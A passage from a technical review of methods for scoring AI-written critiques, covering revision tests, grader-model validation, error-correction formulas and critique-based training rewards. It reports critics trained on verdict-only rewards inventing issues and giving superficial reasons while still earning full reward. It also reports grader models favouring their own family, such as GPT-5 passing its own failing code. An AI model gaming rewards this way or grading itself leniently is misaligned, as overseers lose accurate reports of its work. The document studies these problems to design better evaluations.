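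Two combined scores can measure different things. *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026), a benchmark of long conversations, gives an answer no credit if its main conclusion is wrong, such as recommending lilies, which are toxic to cats, to a cat owner. Otherwise, it gives partial credit for the details, and it ranks models by their average score. A second, strict score counts only answers with every detail right, which indicates how often someone could use an answer without correcting it.

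Publishing the component scores matters because a combined score can hide opposite changes in them. Chen and colleagues sorted responses from seven reasoning models by reasoning length, relative to each model's usual length. The table compares the shortest tenth with the seventh tenth.

| | Shortest tenth | Seventh tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Faults detected | 56.0% | 62.9% |
| Localization | 0.949 | 0.879 |
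| Handling | 0.925 | 0.821 |
| Combined score | 0.525 | 0.534 |
| Detected, located and handled with full marks | 46.6% | 39.1% |

With longer reasoning, the combined score rose slightly, while the share of complete successes fell by 7.5 percentage points. The models noticed more faults but dealt with them less well. A developer who wants as many warnings as possible might prefer longer reasoning, while one who wants answers that need no correction would prefer shorter reasoning. A developer who saw only the combined score would have little reason to choose one over the other.

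Separate verdict and explanation scores can also help explain why a combined score improved. Wu and colleagues tried a method that turns each claim in the reasoning into a question and has the critic answer it by looking at the image again. InternVL2-26B's VISCore rose from 25.2 to 38.7. The share of inputs it labeled incorrect also rose, from 11.1% to 31.4%, so at least some of the gain probably came from correcting its tendency to label too few inputs incorrect. Comparing the separate scores before and after the change would show how much of the remaining gain came from better explanations.

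## Testing whether critiques improve revised answers

Unlike clause-level scoring, a *revision test* doesn't need a reference critique or someone to judge the points outside it. The evaluator gives the critique to a *reviser*, a model or person who rewrites the response, and scores the new version. Scoring requires only the correct final answer for a mathematics problem, or unit tests for code. Sun and colleagues found that critiques with higher MetaCritique scores led to better revisions, so the two approaches often agree.

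### RealCritic and the two CriticBenches

Two benchmarks share the name CriticBench. The 2023 one, by Luo and colleagues, scores only verdicts and treats them as an indirect test of the analysis behind them. The 2024 one, by Lin and colleagues, separately scores how often a model answers questions correctly, how well it judges other responses, and how many responses are correct after it revises them using its own critiques.

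In the 2024 benchmark, 48.4% of the responses were correct before revision. GPT-4 raised this to 70.0%, but the average across 15 models was 46.5%, slightly lower than before revision. When the models revised only the wrong responses, the average was 55.1%. If they revised the wrong responses the same way in both tests, then for every 100 responses in the first test, they corrected about 7 and introduced errors into about 9 that had been correct.

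In *RealCritic*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) object to scoring critiques by their verdicts, as both CriticBenches do. They had Qwen2.5-72B critique solutions to 100 problems from the 2024 CriticBench, and graduate students checked the results. The verdict was right in 81.3% of cases, but in about a third of those cases the critique missed the real error or invented one in a correct solution. The students also classed 14.6% of all critiques as high-quality despite a wrong verdict. That figure means little. When the verdict was wrong, the students checked only whether the analysis contradicted it, so a critique that approved every step of a wrong solution would have counted as high-quality.

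RealCritic scores a model's critiques by the share of revised answers that are correct. The model critiques a solution step by step, stops at the first error, and writes a correction that keeps the earlier steps. Tang and colleagues call this design "closed-loop" because it feeds the critique back into the solution.

The benchmark has three settings. In *cross-critique*, the model critiques 2,093 solutions by other models, about half of them wrong. In *self-critique*, it critiques its own solutions to the same questions. In the *iterative* setting, it reconsiders its critique over several rounds. The table gives the share of correct answers, averaged over eight sets of mathematics and multiple-choice questions.

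| Model | Answering directly | After self-critique | After cross-critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 59.3% | 62.6% | 65.6% |
| Mistral Large | 58.9% | 57.1% | 61.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Math | 67.6% | 62.5% | 58.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 64.0% | 61.0% | 57.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 56.0% | 51.7% | 55.8% |
| GPT-4o | 58.6% | 54.1% | 55.1% |

All six models beat the 50% starting point in cross-critique, but four of them would have scored higher by answering the questions directly, without the supplied solutions.

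Self-critique helped only o1-mini, and some of its gain may have come from fixing the format of its answers. On College Math, o1-mini's direct answers were right only 20% of the time, compared with 40% to 46% for the other models. Self-critique raised its accuracy to 44%. In the iterative setting, three models got steadily worse, while o1-mini kept most of its advantage.

RealCritic cannot separate good critics from good solvers, because the same model writes the critique and the correction. Tang and colleagues checked 100 outputs for signs that the model had solved the problem from scratch, and found that 98% followed the required procedure. But a model can follow the procedure and still take the correction from its own solution.

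### What the reviser would have done anyway

Revisers can improve a response without any critique, just by reading it again. Suppose 50 of 100 answers are wrong, and the same reviser works on them with and without critiques:

| | Without critiques | With critiques | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers repaired | 20 | 30 | +10 |
| Correct answers broken | 3 | 10 | +7 |
| Correct after revision | 67 | 70 | +3 |

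The number of correct answers rises from 50 to 70, but the critiques account for only 3 of those 20 additional correct answers. With 100 answers, a difference of 3 could easily be due to chance (p is at least 0.6 by McNemar's test).

*What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?* (Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect using 13 open models as students, which solve problems, and teachers, which criticize failed attempts. Each student had up to ten attempts and stopped once an automatic checker accepted its answer. The table shows the average gain over the first attempt, in percentage points.

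| Problems | Retrying alone | With its own feedback | With the best teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omni-MATH (mathematics) | 20.7 | 24.7 | 36.9 |
| Codeforces (programming) | 17.8 | 23.8 | 35.1 |
| BBEH Linguini (linguistic puzzles) | 7.6 | 9.1 | 17.6 |
| ARC-AGI1 (grid puzzles) | 11.6 | 17.1 | 23.1 |

Retrying alone produced about half the gain that students made with the best teacher. The gains in the last column are also somewhat inflated, because the researchers picked the best teacher for each student after seeing the results. Students also stopped at their first correct answer, so feedback could not turn a correct answer into a wrong one.

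Critiques look more valuable in *Asymmetric Capacity Allocation in Self-Refinement Pipelines* (Yang, Harris and colleagues, 2026). On the four tasks scored in percentages, critiques from a tiny model, Qwen3-0.6B, raised results by 5 to 11 points over revision without a critique. One likely reason for the difference is that these revisers had a single attempt, while the students could retry up to nine times.

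Li and colleagues use a revision test alongside their reference-based scores for EnGRICH because a critique can match a reference even if a reviser can't act on it. But they compare answering once with sampling several answers, choosing one and editing it. Some of the measured gain therefore comes from having several answers to choose from, so the comparison does not isolate the value of the critique.

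### Controls for a revision test

The most important control is to run the same reviser with the same prompt and number of attempts, but without a critique. *No More Stale Feedback* (2026) does this for AI agents and reports that eight attempts guided by a critic gained consistently more than eight fresh attempts without one.

A second control gives the reviser a critique of a different response. This tests whether the content matters, or whether any criticism prompts the reviser to try harder. Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, used both controls on writing tasks. The first drafts averaged 72.33 out of 100, and Qwen3-8B revised them under each condition:

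| Feedback given to the reviser | Change in score |
|---|---|
| None | +0.97 |
| The same general advice for every draft | +1.01 |
| A trained critic's critique of another draft | +0.55 |
| The trained critic's critique of this draft | +2.78 |
| An untrained 120B model's critique of this draft | +1.49 |

Revisions made with the trained critic's feedback scored 1.81 points higher than revisions made without feedback, so about a third of the critic's apparent gain would have happened anyway. Feedback from the much larger untrained model added only 0.52 points. The mismatched critiques led to lower scores than no feedback, probably because some of their advice was wrong for the draft, so subtracting their score would overstate the critic's value.

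A third control is to tell the reviser to change only what the critique mentions. Without this rule, a capable reviser given critique C of the averaging function might notice the skipped reading while editing, and the evaluator would wrongly credit critique C with the repair. The reviser might not follow the rule, so the evaluator should also compare the original and revised answers. For a chain of reasoning, the rule has to allow changes to later steps that depend on the error, as RealCritic's instructions do.

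The restriction also keeps a reviser's errors from counting against the critic. Yang and colleagues examined 50 cases in which their smallest reviser had made an answer worse. In 41 of them, the reviser had changed correct parts of the answer even though the critique was not misleading.

### Counting repairs and damage separately

In the example with 100 answers, the critiques raise the share of wrong answers that the reviser repairs from 40% to 60%, but they also raise the share of correct answers that it breaks from 6% to 20%. If those rates stay the same but only 20 of the 100 answers start out wrong, the reviser ends with about 83 correct answers without critiques and 76 with them. At these rates, the critiques help only if more than 41% of the original answers are wrong.

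A critic can therefore produce a net gain on a balanced test set and still do harm in use. A test set with only wrong answers is worse, because it has no correct answers for the critic to damage. RealCritic includes such a set as an extra test, but Tang and colleagues also counted repairs and damage separately on the main test set. In cross-critique, the models made large gains by repairing wrong answers to grade-school problems, but broke many correct answers to specialist science questions.

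*CriticGen* (2026) reports that its revisions improved 73.2% of answers, left 20.1% unchanged and made 6.7% worse. Mistral-7B's revisions improved 56.7% and made 27.4% worse. The study also reports a "non-degradation rate", which counts improved and unchanged answers together, but a reviser that changed nothing would score 100% on it. Each comparison covers only the criterion that the critique addressed, so a revision that fixed one aspect and spoiled another would count as an improvement.

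### Using the same reviser for every critic

A revision score depends on both the critic and the reviser, and the reviser usually matters more. Cupiał and colleagues found that the choice of student (the reviser) explained 77% to 97% of the variation in gains between pairs, while the choice of teacher (the critic) explained 1% to 12%. Yang and colleagues found that results on a program-optimization task varied by 4 percentage points across critic sizes and by 50 across reviser sizes.

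An evaluator comparing critics has to give them all the same reviser. Otherwise, a mediocre critic can outscore a good one because its reviser is stronger. The evaluator should use the reviser that will receive the critiques in practice, or repeat the test with several revisers. Differences between critics may be small, so the test needs many responses to detect them.

A weak reviser can also hide differences in critique quality. Kim and colleagues replaced small critics with larger ones but kept the same reviser. A model judge rated the larger critics' feedback higher in all five comparisons, but the revisions improved by at most 0.15 points on a ten-point scale. Using a larger reviser with the same critiques improved the revisions by 0.31 to 0.56 points.

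### What a revision test misses

A true critique can still fail if the reviser cannot carry it out. In one case from Kim and colleagues, a large critic recommended redesigning a martial-arts story's symbolism, climax and ending together. The judge scored that critique 9.00 out of 10 and a smaller critic's more modest suggestions 8.33, but the reviser followed the modest suggestions much more closely (8.75 compared with 3.50). Kim and colleagues chose this case as an illustration, so it does not show how common the problem is.

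Revisers can also fail to use clear, accurate advice. In *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4.1 mini wrote feedback with access to the correct answer, and models had up to ten rounds to fix their mistakes. The models still scored lower than they could have by using all of the feedback. For two versions of Claude 3.7, failure to use good feedback accounted for 63% to 100% of the remaining errors, depending on the version and the test. Newer models may do better, but a revision test would give no credit for the good feedback that these models failed to use.

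Critiques that reveal the answer can get too much credit. "The answer should be 42" doesn't explain the mistake, but it earns full marks if 42 is right. Jiang and colleagues had a program replace the final answer in each critique with "[masked]". This leaves the intermediate steps visible, so a critique can still reveal most of a solution. Cupiał and colleagues used a model to look for leaks on two of their problem sets and found them in no more than 5% of teachers' messages.

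Leaks matter most when the critic has access to the answer key. But a critic can also solve the problem and pass on its solution, so it helps to report how often the critic answers the same questions correctly on its own. If a reviser with critiques is no more accurate than the critic alone, the system could have used the critic's answers instead.

The result also depends on how the evaluator scores the revision. Unit tests for the averaging function would not detect a corrected description, so a critique that led to that correction would get no credit. For essays and other open-ended work, a model usually compares the original and revised versions. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) found that feedback led to more improvements in content, such as factual corrections, but that the model judge favored changes in style.

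A revision may also succeed even though the critique was vague or irrelevant. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) therefore keeps a critique only if the revised answer is correct and a separate check finds the critique relevant and useful. Kim and colleagues have a judge read the response, critique and revision together and decide whether the critique identified a real weakness, whether the reviser followed it, and whether that aspect of the response improved. Both methods require some of the judging that a revision test was meant to avoid.

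A model that revises answers is also a poor substitute for a human reader. Given critique B of the averaging function, a strong model might fix all six real flaws and ignore the four false ones in seconds. Critique B would then score higher than critique A, even though a programmer would have to investigate each false alarm. A person may also need an explanation of a flaw that a model could fix without one.

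If people will read the critiques, people should make the revisions in the test. *Investigating Learner-Aware Design of LLM-Generated Educational Feedback* (2026) measured how accurately learners revised their answers and how they rated the feedback. The baseline feedback had the highest revision accuracy whether or not the study excluded feedback that revealed the answer. With that feedback excluded, the differences for two of the feedback elements studied, keywords and coverage, were no longer statistically significant. When the critic reviews code, the evaluator should also record how long each revision takes, because two programmers can produce the same corrected function after very different amounts of wasted work.

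## Checking the grader that scores critiques

Having people revise every response or judge every point is expensive, so most critique scores come from a grader model. If the grader mistakenly credits a critique with flaws it never mentions, the critic's recall comes out too high. If this happens more for some critics than for others, the ranking can be wrong. To check for these errors, people have to score a sample of the same critiques and compare their scores with the grader's.

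### Three levels of agreement

In the first comparison, a person and the grader each decide whether a critique makes a given point, and the evaluator calculates how often they agree. As with verdicts, raw agreement can mislead. In the RTLReviewBench audit, 93% agreement corresponded to a kappa of only 0.54, because nearly all the reasons were grounded.

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) compared 21 graders with human labels on three benchmarks. On MT-Bench, a set of paired chatbot answers, Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with people 84.9% of the time, but its kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.51. The correction probably doesn't explain the whole gap, since 84.9% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70 even if chance agreement were 50%. The percentage leaves out pairs that people called a tie, and the kappa probably includes them. An evaluator should calculate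 both on the same items.

The second comparison usually measures the correlation between the grader's scores and people's scores for whole critiques. The third ranks the critics by human scores and by the grader's scores, then compares the two rankings. A grader can do well at one level and badly at another. Random mistakes on single points mostly cancel out in an average over hundreds of critiques. A small but consistent preference for one critic can reverse a close ranking, even though it hardly lowers agreement on single points.

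All three comparisons need a human baseline, because people also disagree with each other. It also helps to check which outputs the disagreements are on. In *Beyond Text Matching* (2026), a study of model outputs that help people understand compiled programs, three people differed by at least two points on 253 of 1,233 outputs. The average model score differed from the human score by at least that much on 149 outputs, only 23 of which were among the 253. Most of the graders' large errors were therefore on outputs where people roughly agreed.

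A grader that does well on one task may do poorly on another, so a grader of critiques needs to be tested on critiques. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of Norman and colleagues' 21 graders on MT-Bench but twentieth on JudgeBench, which tests objective correctness.

### CriticEval and the value of a reference critique

CriticEval (Lan et al., 2024) tested how much a reference critique helps the grader. Three experts scored critiques written by four models, and four graders then scored the same critiques with and without a reference. One of the graders, GPT-3.5-turbo, had also written some of the critiques. GPT-4-turbo drafted the references, and human experts checked and revised them. The table shows the rank correlation between the graders' scores and the experts' scores.

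| Grader | With a reference | Without a reference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 0.66 | 0.47 |
| Qwen-1.5-72B | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| Claude-instant-1 | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.17 | 0.16 |

People averaged 0.79, so the best grader was clearly worse than a person, even with a reference. It came closer on two other tasks, for which people scored another 450 outputs. GPT-4 reached 0.82 on revised responses, against 0.87 for people, and 0.70 on critiques that compare two responses, against 0.77 for people.

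These graders are now old, but *RAVEL* (2026), a test of model-written texts, also found that references matter. Removing the reference reduced the grader's agreement with people more than removing any other part of the grading instructions.

The references may also have given an advantage to GPT-4-turbo, which drafted them and was one of the critics being graded. GPT-4 graded the critiques on a scale from 1 to 10, with the reference fixed at 8. GPT-4-turbo's critiques of single responses averaged 7.84. It may well have been the best critic of its time, but some of that score could reflect its critiques' resemblance to the references.

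Lan and colleagues also checked the scores against a revision test. On mathematics and code, critiques by InternLM2-20B scored 7.53, just below the reference critiques' score of 8. When InternLM2-20B revised the benchmark's responses using its own critiques, 10% of the revisions passed, compared with 50% when it used the references. Part of that difference may come from leaked answers, because GPT-4-turbo had the correct answers when it drafted the references. Still, the grader's scores ranked the two sources of critiques correctly but gave little indication of the size of the gap between them.

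### Which grading tasks models do reliably

Models are good at deciding whether a critique mentions a known flaw. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge this in reviews of flawed claims, and one of the researchers independently labeled 100 of the reviews. The model and the researcher agreed on 95, for a kappa of 0.90. In all five disagreements, the researcher gave credit and the model did not, so the model was slightly too strict.

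Graders are much less consistent about points that are missing from the reference. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) used panels of three models to grade reviews of scientific papers. When the models matched reviews to a list of inserted errors, the correlations between pairs of graders were 0.90 to 0.93. When they judged whether other complaints were real problems or false alarms, the correlations fell to between 0.32 and 0.58, which shows that at least some of the graders were often wrong. The higher correlations on the first task don't prove that the graders were right, because they only measure agreement between models.

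Severity is also hard to grade. *PRISM* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for reviews of machine-learning papers, compared its grader with people on several tasks. Agreement (kappa) was 0.53 for sorting comments by topic and 0.33 for rating the severity of flaws. The grader had an F1 of 0.88 for deciding whether a flaw was valid, but that may mean little. If 80% of the flaws were valid, a grader that called every flaw valid would score about the same.

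Recall against a good reference is therefore the most trustworthy of the model-graded scores. Truth precision and severity weights need more human checking.

### Graders that favor their own family

A grader may favor critiques by models from its own family, as when one Qwen model grades another of a different size. High ratings for its own family may be deserved, so this bias has to be measured carefully. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, compared two measures on four families of older open models. The first compared each grader's support for its own family's answers with its support for the other families' answers. By that measure, Qwen favored itself by 16 percentage points and Yi not at all, but this mostly reflected which family wrote better answers. The second compared the support a family's answers got from their own family's grader with the support they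 got from the other graders. By this fairer measure, Qwen and Yi each favored themselves by 7.6 points, and all four families favored themselves by 3.4 to 8.4 points.

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, found the same tendency in yes-or-no decisions about single criteria, which are similar to decisions about single points. Some of the criteria were unit tests, so a program could check the grader's decisions. GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to mark a failed test as passed when the code was its own as when it came from an unrelated model. Such errors were rare, since 97% of its decisions were correct overall. On medical conversations, where the criteria are more subjective, GPT-5 scored itself about 4 points out of 100 higher than a panel of other models did, after adjustment for its general leniency.

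Graders don't always favor themselves. Llama graders did not in the medical test. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) had models grade written feedback. Its Gemma and Llama graders favored their own families by 3.8 and 2.6 percentage points, but its Qwen grader was 2.8 points harsher on its own family.

Hiding the critic's name may remove little of the grader's bias. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, hiding names removed only about 8% of it. Graders may prefer text that resembles their own. When Awuni and colleagues adjusted for how predictable each answer was to the grader, the family effect fell by 61%.

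### Long critiques and confident ones

Norman and colleagues found almost no connection between length and preference on MT-Bench, with correlations below 0.011 for all 21 graders. Lan and colleagues saw no sign that GPT-4 gave longer critiques higher scores when it had a concise reference. Length can still mislead a grader, however. *CURE* (2025), a benchmark on cultural understanding, examined 78 responses on which people and the grader strongly disagreed, and found that the grader had mistaken length for logical consistency in 24% of them.

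The evidence on tone is more indirect. *Beyond Text Matching* lists fluent but unsupported text as one of the three main patterns of disagreement between graders and people. A critique that confidently states an invented flaw might also score too high. An evaluator can test this by rewriting some critiques to sound more tentative while keeping the same points, then checking whether the scores change.

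### How grader errors distort recall

The effect of errors on single points is easy to calculate. In this section, let *r* be the critic's true recall, *s* the share of true matches that the grader credits, and *f* the share of missed points that it wrongly credits. Out of all the points in the reference critiques, the critic makes a share *r*, and the grader credits *r* × *s* of them. The critic misses the other 1 − *r*, and the grader credits (1 − *r*) × *f* of those. Therefore:

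observed recall = *r* × *s* + (1 − *r*) × *f*

Suppose *s* is 0.90 and *f* is 0.15. A critic with a true recall of 0.40 gets 0.36 + 0.09 = 0.45, and a critic with a true recall of 0.80 gets 0.72 + 0.03 = 0.75. The gap between them shrinks from 40 points to 30, because the formula multiplies every true difference by *s* − *f*, or 0.75. Scores are too high for critics with a true recall below 0.60 and too low for critics above it.

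Solving the equation for *r* gives the correction:

*r* = (observed recall − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

For the two critics, this gives 0.30/0.75 = 0.40 and 0.60/0.75 = 0.80. This is the same correction used earlier for a critic's verdicts, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces it to a 1978 method for imperfect medical screening tests. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, the grader credited 39 of the 44 reviews that named the flaw and none of the other 56, so *s* was 0.89 and *f* was 0. The correction raises the observed rate from 39% to 44%.

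The correction also works for truth precision if you measure *s* and *f* by checking how well the grader distinguishes true points from false ones.

### When the correction fails

The correction assumes that *s* and *f* are the same for every critic, but family preference violates this assumption. Suppose critic X has a true recall of 0.60 and critic Y has 0.55, but the grader belongs to Y's family and wrongly credits 30% of Y's missed points, compared with 15% of X's. With *s* at 0.90 for both, X's observed recall is 0.60 and Y's is 0.63. Correcting both with the average *f* of 0.225 widens Y's false lead from 3 points to more than 4.

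Fiedler found such a case in real data. Two models' true accuracies on a set of mathematics questions differed by 0.3 percentage points. Uncorrected grades put the better model 4 to 5 points behind, depending on the grader. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates increased its deficit to between 6 and 9 points, with confidence intervals that excluded zero.

Fiedler got better results with a method that uses a human-scored sample for each model. Suppose one critic's recall on a sample is 0.42 when scored by people and 0.50 when scored by the grader, and the grader's figure for the full set is 0.47. In its simplest form, the method subtracts the grader's sample figure from its full-set figure and adds the result to the human figure, which gives 0.42 + (0.47 − 0.50) = 0.39. This takes more human work because people have to score some critiques by every critic, and the method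 still overestimated the difference between the two models on biology questions, where the graders were poor.

The error rates must also apply to the same kind of decision as the score. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* describes a grader that compared pairs of points from different reviews. It correctly identified 87.1% of matches and 96.8% of non-matches, so *f* was 0.032 per pair. Because few pairs truly match, even this low rate can produce a large share of false matches. If 3.4% of pairs match, the grader would label about 6% as matches, and about half of those would be false.

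An error rate for pairs can't be used directly to correct recall. If the grader compares a reference point the critic missed with each of the critic's points in turn, each comparison is another chance for a false match. With an *f* of 0.032 per pair and independent errors, a critique with two points gets false credit for a missed point 6% of the time, and one with ten points gets it 28% of the time. Long critiques would get inflated recall even from a grader with no preference for length.

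The correction also assumes that the human labels are correct and that *s* is well above *f*. If *s* and *f* are equal, the observed recall does not depend on the true recall. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a grader that flagged no defects in one set of conversations, and no formula can recover the true rate from that. Sampling error can also push the corrected value below 0 or above 1. With the error rates above, an observed recall of 0.10 corrects to −0.07.

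### The extra uncertainty

The corrected score is less certain than the observed one, because *s* and *f* are themselves estimates. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* gives a formula for the variance. In the notation used here, with *o* for observed recall, it is:

variance of *r* = [*o*(1 − *o*)/*n* + *r*² × *s*(1 − *s*)/*m*₁ + (1 − *r*)² × *f*(1 − *f*)/*m*₀] / (*s* − *f*)²

Here *n* is the number of reference points the grader scored. People checked *m*₁ points the critic really made and *m*₀ that it missed.

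For the critic with an observed recall of 0.45, suppose *n* is 400 and people checked 100 points of each kind. The observed score has a 95% margin of error of about 5 percentage points, and the corrected score of 0.40 has a margin of about 9. If people had checked only 20 points of each kind, the corrected score's margin would be about 16. The real margins are probably wider because points from the same response are not independent.

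Dividing by *s* − *f* causes much of the increase in uncertainty, so a better grader reduces uncertainty as well as bias. When recall is low, errors on missed points matter most, so people should check more of the missed points.

### A pilot in which the grader decided the result

*When the Knowledge Runs Out* (Mohammadi, November 2026) reports a small test that shows how much can depend on the grader. Two models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B, answered three-part questions using reference material that often covered only some of the parts. For example, a student asks whether an overseas degree qualifies, what English score is required and whether a 70% average is enough, but the material covers only the first two. A good answer uses the material for the covered parts and makes no claim about the rest.

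Each model answered all 30 cases five times. The grader gave a verdict on every part, with a separate verdict for a correct answer that added an unsupported claim. Mohammadi then had a second model grade the same answers.

| | Graded by Claude Haiku 4.5 | Graded by Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Parts handled correctly by Claude Haiku 4.5 | 54% | 30% |
| Parts handled correctly by Llama 3.1 8B | 44% | 32% |
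| Difference | +10 points (1 to 19) | −2 points (−11 to 8) |

With the first grader, Claude Haiku 4.5 was ahead of Llama, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference excluded zero. The difference disappeared with the second grader, Claude Sonnet 5.5, mainly because it found many more added claims. Added claims rose from 25% to 56% of the covered parts in Claude Haiku 4.5's answers and from 26% to 41% in Llama's.

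Claude Haiku 4.5 had graded its own answers, so self-preference may have contributed. Mohammadi thinks general leniency explains most of the change, but notes that the data can't separate the two. The original lead was also fragile, since its interval only just excluded zero. A larger difference remained with the second grader. When the models were instructed to answer only from the material, Claude Haiku 4.5 led by 99% to 87% with the first grader and 90% to 81% with the second.

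It is hard to say which grader was right. Mohammadi labeled 30 parts from the answers written under those stricter instructions, without seeing the graders' verdicts, and agreed with Claude Haiku 4.5 on 20 and with Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 22. In most disagreements, Mohammadi saw an added claim in a covered part and the grader did not. After rereading the ten disagreements with Claude Haiku 4.5, he decided that the grader had been wrong about three, he had been wrong about five, and two were borderline. In the three that the grader missed, the answer made a stronger claim than the material did, such as a flat "no" where the material said "many job sites prohibit bots". Graders of critiques face the same difficulty when a critic exaggerates a real flaw.

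Changing a few labels can generally erase a small difference. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), changing 7 of 600 labels would have erased a difference of 2.3 percentage points between two sets of responses.

### A protocol for using a grader

1. Remove the critics' names from the critiques and shuffle the order. The people who check the grader should not see its decisions either, because they may defer to them. Blinding is cheap, but it leaves most family preference in place.

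2. Use graders from at least two families, and the same graders for every critic. Families that have no critic in the comparison are the best choice. Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote of five families reduced self-preference without eliminating it, so the evaluator should also compare the rankings from each grader separately. If two critics change places, the evidence doesn't support ranking one above the other.

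3. Have two people independently score a random sample of critiques from every critic, then settle their disagreements. This gives the human baseline as well as *s* and *f* for each critic. A small sample can only catch large problems. With 49 items, the number in Wang and colleagues' comparison of graders, 90% agreement has a confidence interval of about 78% to 96%. The check also needs repeating whenever the scoring rules change. Mohammadi's kappa was 0.89 before the verdict for added claims existed and 0.45 in the next round of labeling, although some of the new disagreements were the human labeler's own mistakes.

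4. Fix the grader's exact version, prompt and settings before scoring any critics, and save its raw output. Norman and colleagues warn that providers sometimes change hosted models without notice. If a version disappears, the evaluator should test its replacement on the saved human-scored sample and regrade every critic, because scores from two graders are not comparable. Getting the same scores twice shows only that the grader is consistent. Qwen 3 8B had a test-retest reliability of 0.99 in Norman and colleagues' study, partly because it so consistently favored answers in one position.

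## Using critique scores as training rewards

An evaluation scores critiques that already exist, but using the score as a training reward changes the critic in whatever way raises the score. A grading mistake that affects one critique in a hundred during an evaluation can affect most of them after training, because training makes rewarded behavior more common.

*GRPO* (group relative policy optimization) is a popular training method. The critic writes several critiques of the same response, and each receives a reward. Training then makes the critiques with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely, so only reward differences within the group matter.

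### Rewarding the verdict alone

The simplest reward depends only on the verdict. *Critique-Coder*, for example, rewards a critique of a solution only if the critique's final "true" or "false" matches the label.

Shao and colleagues started the same way when they trained the proof checker for DeepSeekMath-V2. The reward was 1 minus the distance between the checker's score for a proof and an expert's score. They noticed that a checker could give a flawed proof the right score, invent every issue it listed, and still earn the full reward.

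Verdict-only training can also make explanations worse than they were before. Lai and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B to choose between two responses, in one run rewarding every correct verdict and in another rewarding a correct verdict only if the reason was also right. The table shows the results on HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences with written reasons.

| | Correct verdicts | Correct verdicts with a mismatched reason | Verdict and reason both right |
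|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 74.1% | 40.0% | 44.5% |
| Verdict-only reward | 75.5% | 46.9% | 40.1% |
| Reward for both | 76.3% | 29.2% | 54.0% |

Rewarding only verdicts during training improved accuracy by 1.4 points but reduced the number of fully correct outputs. Rewarding both verdicts and critiques improved all the results, including the verdicts. Kong and colleagues likewise found that rewarding explanations worked better than rewarding verdicts alone for proof checking.

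*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* reports that after verdict-only training, 62% of a critic's reasons praised one response without comparing it to the other, up from 18%. Vague claims such as "the code has a logical error" also became more common. Checking a response takes more work than relying on a superficial cue, but it earns the same reward when both lead to the same verdict. Verdict rewards rose almost identically in the verdict-only run and in a run that also rewarded reasons, so a team watching only the critic's verdict accuracy would have missed the decline in the quality of its reasons.

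The damage can carry over to models that learn from the critic. Lai and colleagues used several critics to train the same model, which averaged 53.9 on eight benchmarks beforehand. An untrained 8B critic raised that average to 58.1. The same critic raised it to only 57.6 after being trained on verdicts alone, but to 59.7 after being trained on both verdicts and critiques. Across all the critics, the share of outputs with both parts right correlated with the final results at 0.92 to 0.96, compared with 0.22 to 0.38 for verdict accuracy. The exact correlations are uncertain because there were only a few critics, most of them versions of the same two models.

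### A second model that checks the issues

Shao and colleagues closed the loophole by training a second model to review the checker's critiques. This *meta-verifier* decides whether the reported issues exist and whether they justify the score. It learned from critiques that experts had rated 0, 0.5 or 1. The checker's new reward was a product:

reward = format × score accuracy × critique quality

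The format term is 1 if the output has the required parts and 0 otherwise. If the checker gives a flawed proof exactly the right score but invents the issues it reports, critique quality is 0 and so is the reward.

On proofs held out from training, average critique quality rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the scores stayed the same. But the meta-verifier measured that quality, and its ratings were also part of the reward. The checker probably learned, to some extent, both to report only real issues and to write critiques that the meta-verifier rates highly. The published figures can't show how much each contributed to the increase.

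Some indirect evidence suggests that the meta-verifier was useful. In the last two rounds of training, the checker and the meta-verifier together labeled new proofs without human help, and Shao and colleagues report that these labels agreed well with expert judgments. That comparison covered the labels for whole proofs, so some critiques could still have contained invented issues. Experts could test the 0.96 average directly by rating 100 critiques from before the change and 100 from after it. If the true averages were 0.85 and 0.96, the margin of error on the difference would be about 0.08 at most, small enough to confirm a gain of 0.11.

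*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* reports that a critic rewarded only for its explanations gave verdicts that contradicted them, because the reward didn't depend on the verdict.

### Human critiques as the standard

Wang and colleagues trained critics of paired responses with RM-NLHF, a method that compares the critic's points with a human critique. They first found that a correct preference came with a flawed critique 26.1% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44.2% for RM-R1, a 7B reward model. On mathematics problems, by contrast, correct answers rarely came with invalid reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the critiques, including its own, so self-preference may partly explain its lower rate of flawed critiques.

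The researchers then needed a grading method cheap enough to use throughout training. They labeled 49 critiques by hand as correct or incorrect and used them to compare three models and several methods. In the direct method, the grader decided whether a critique was correct. In the others, it extracted points from the human's and the critic's critiques and measured how well they matched. The "core" versions first removed nitpicks from both. The table shows how many of the 49 critiques each method graded in agreement with the labels.

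| Method | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5-mini | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct judgment | 36 | 24 | 13 |
| All points, precision | 39 | 36 | 38 |
| All points, recall | 46 | 40 | 37 |
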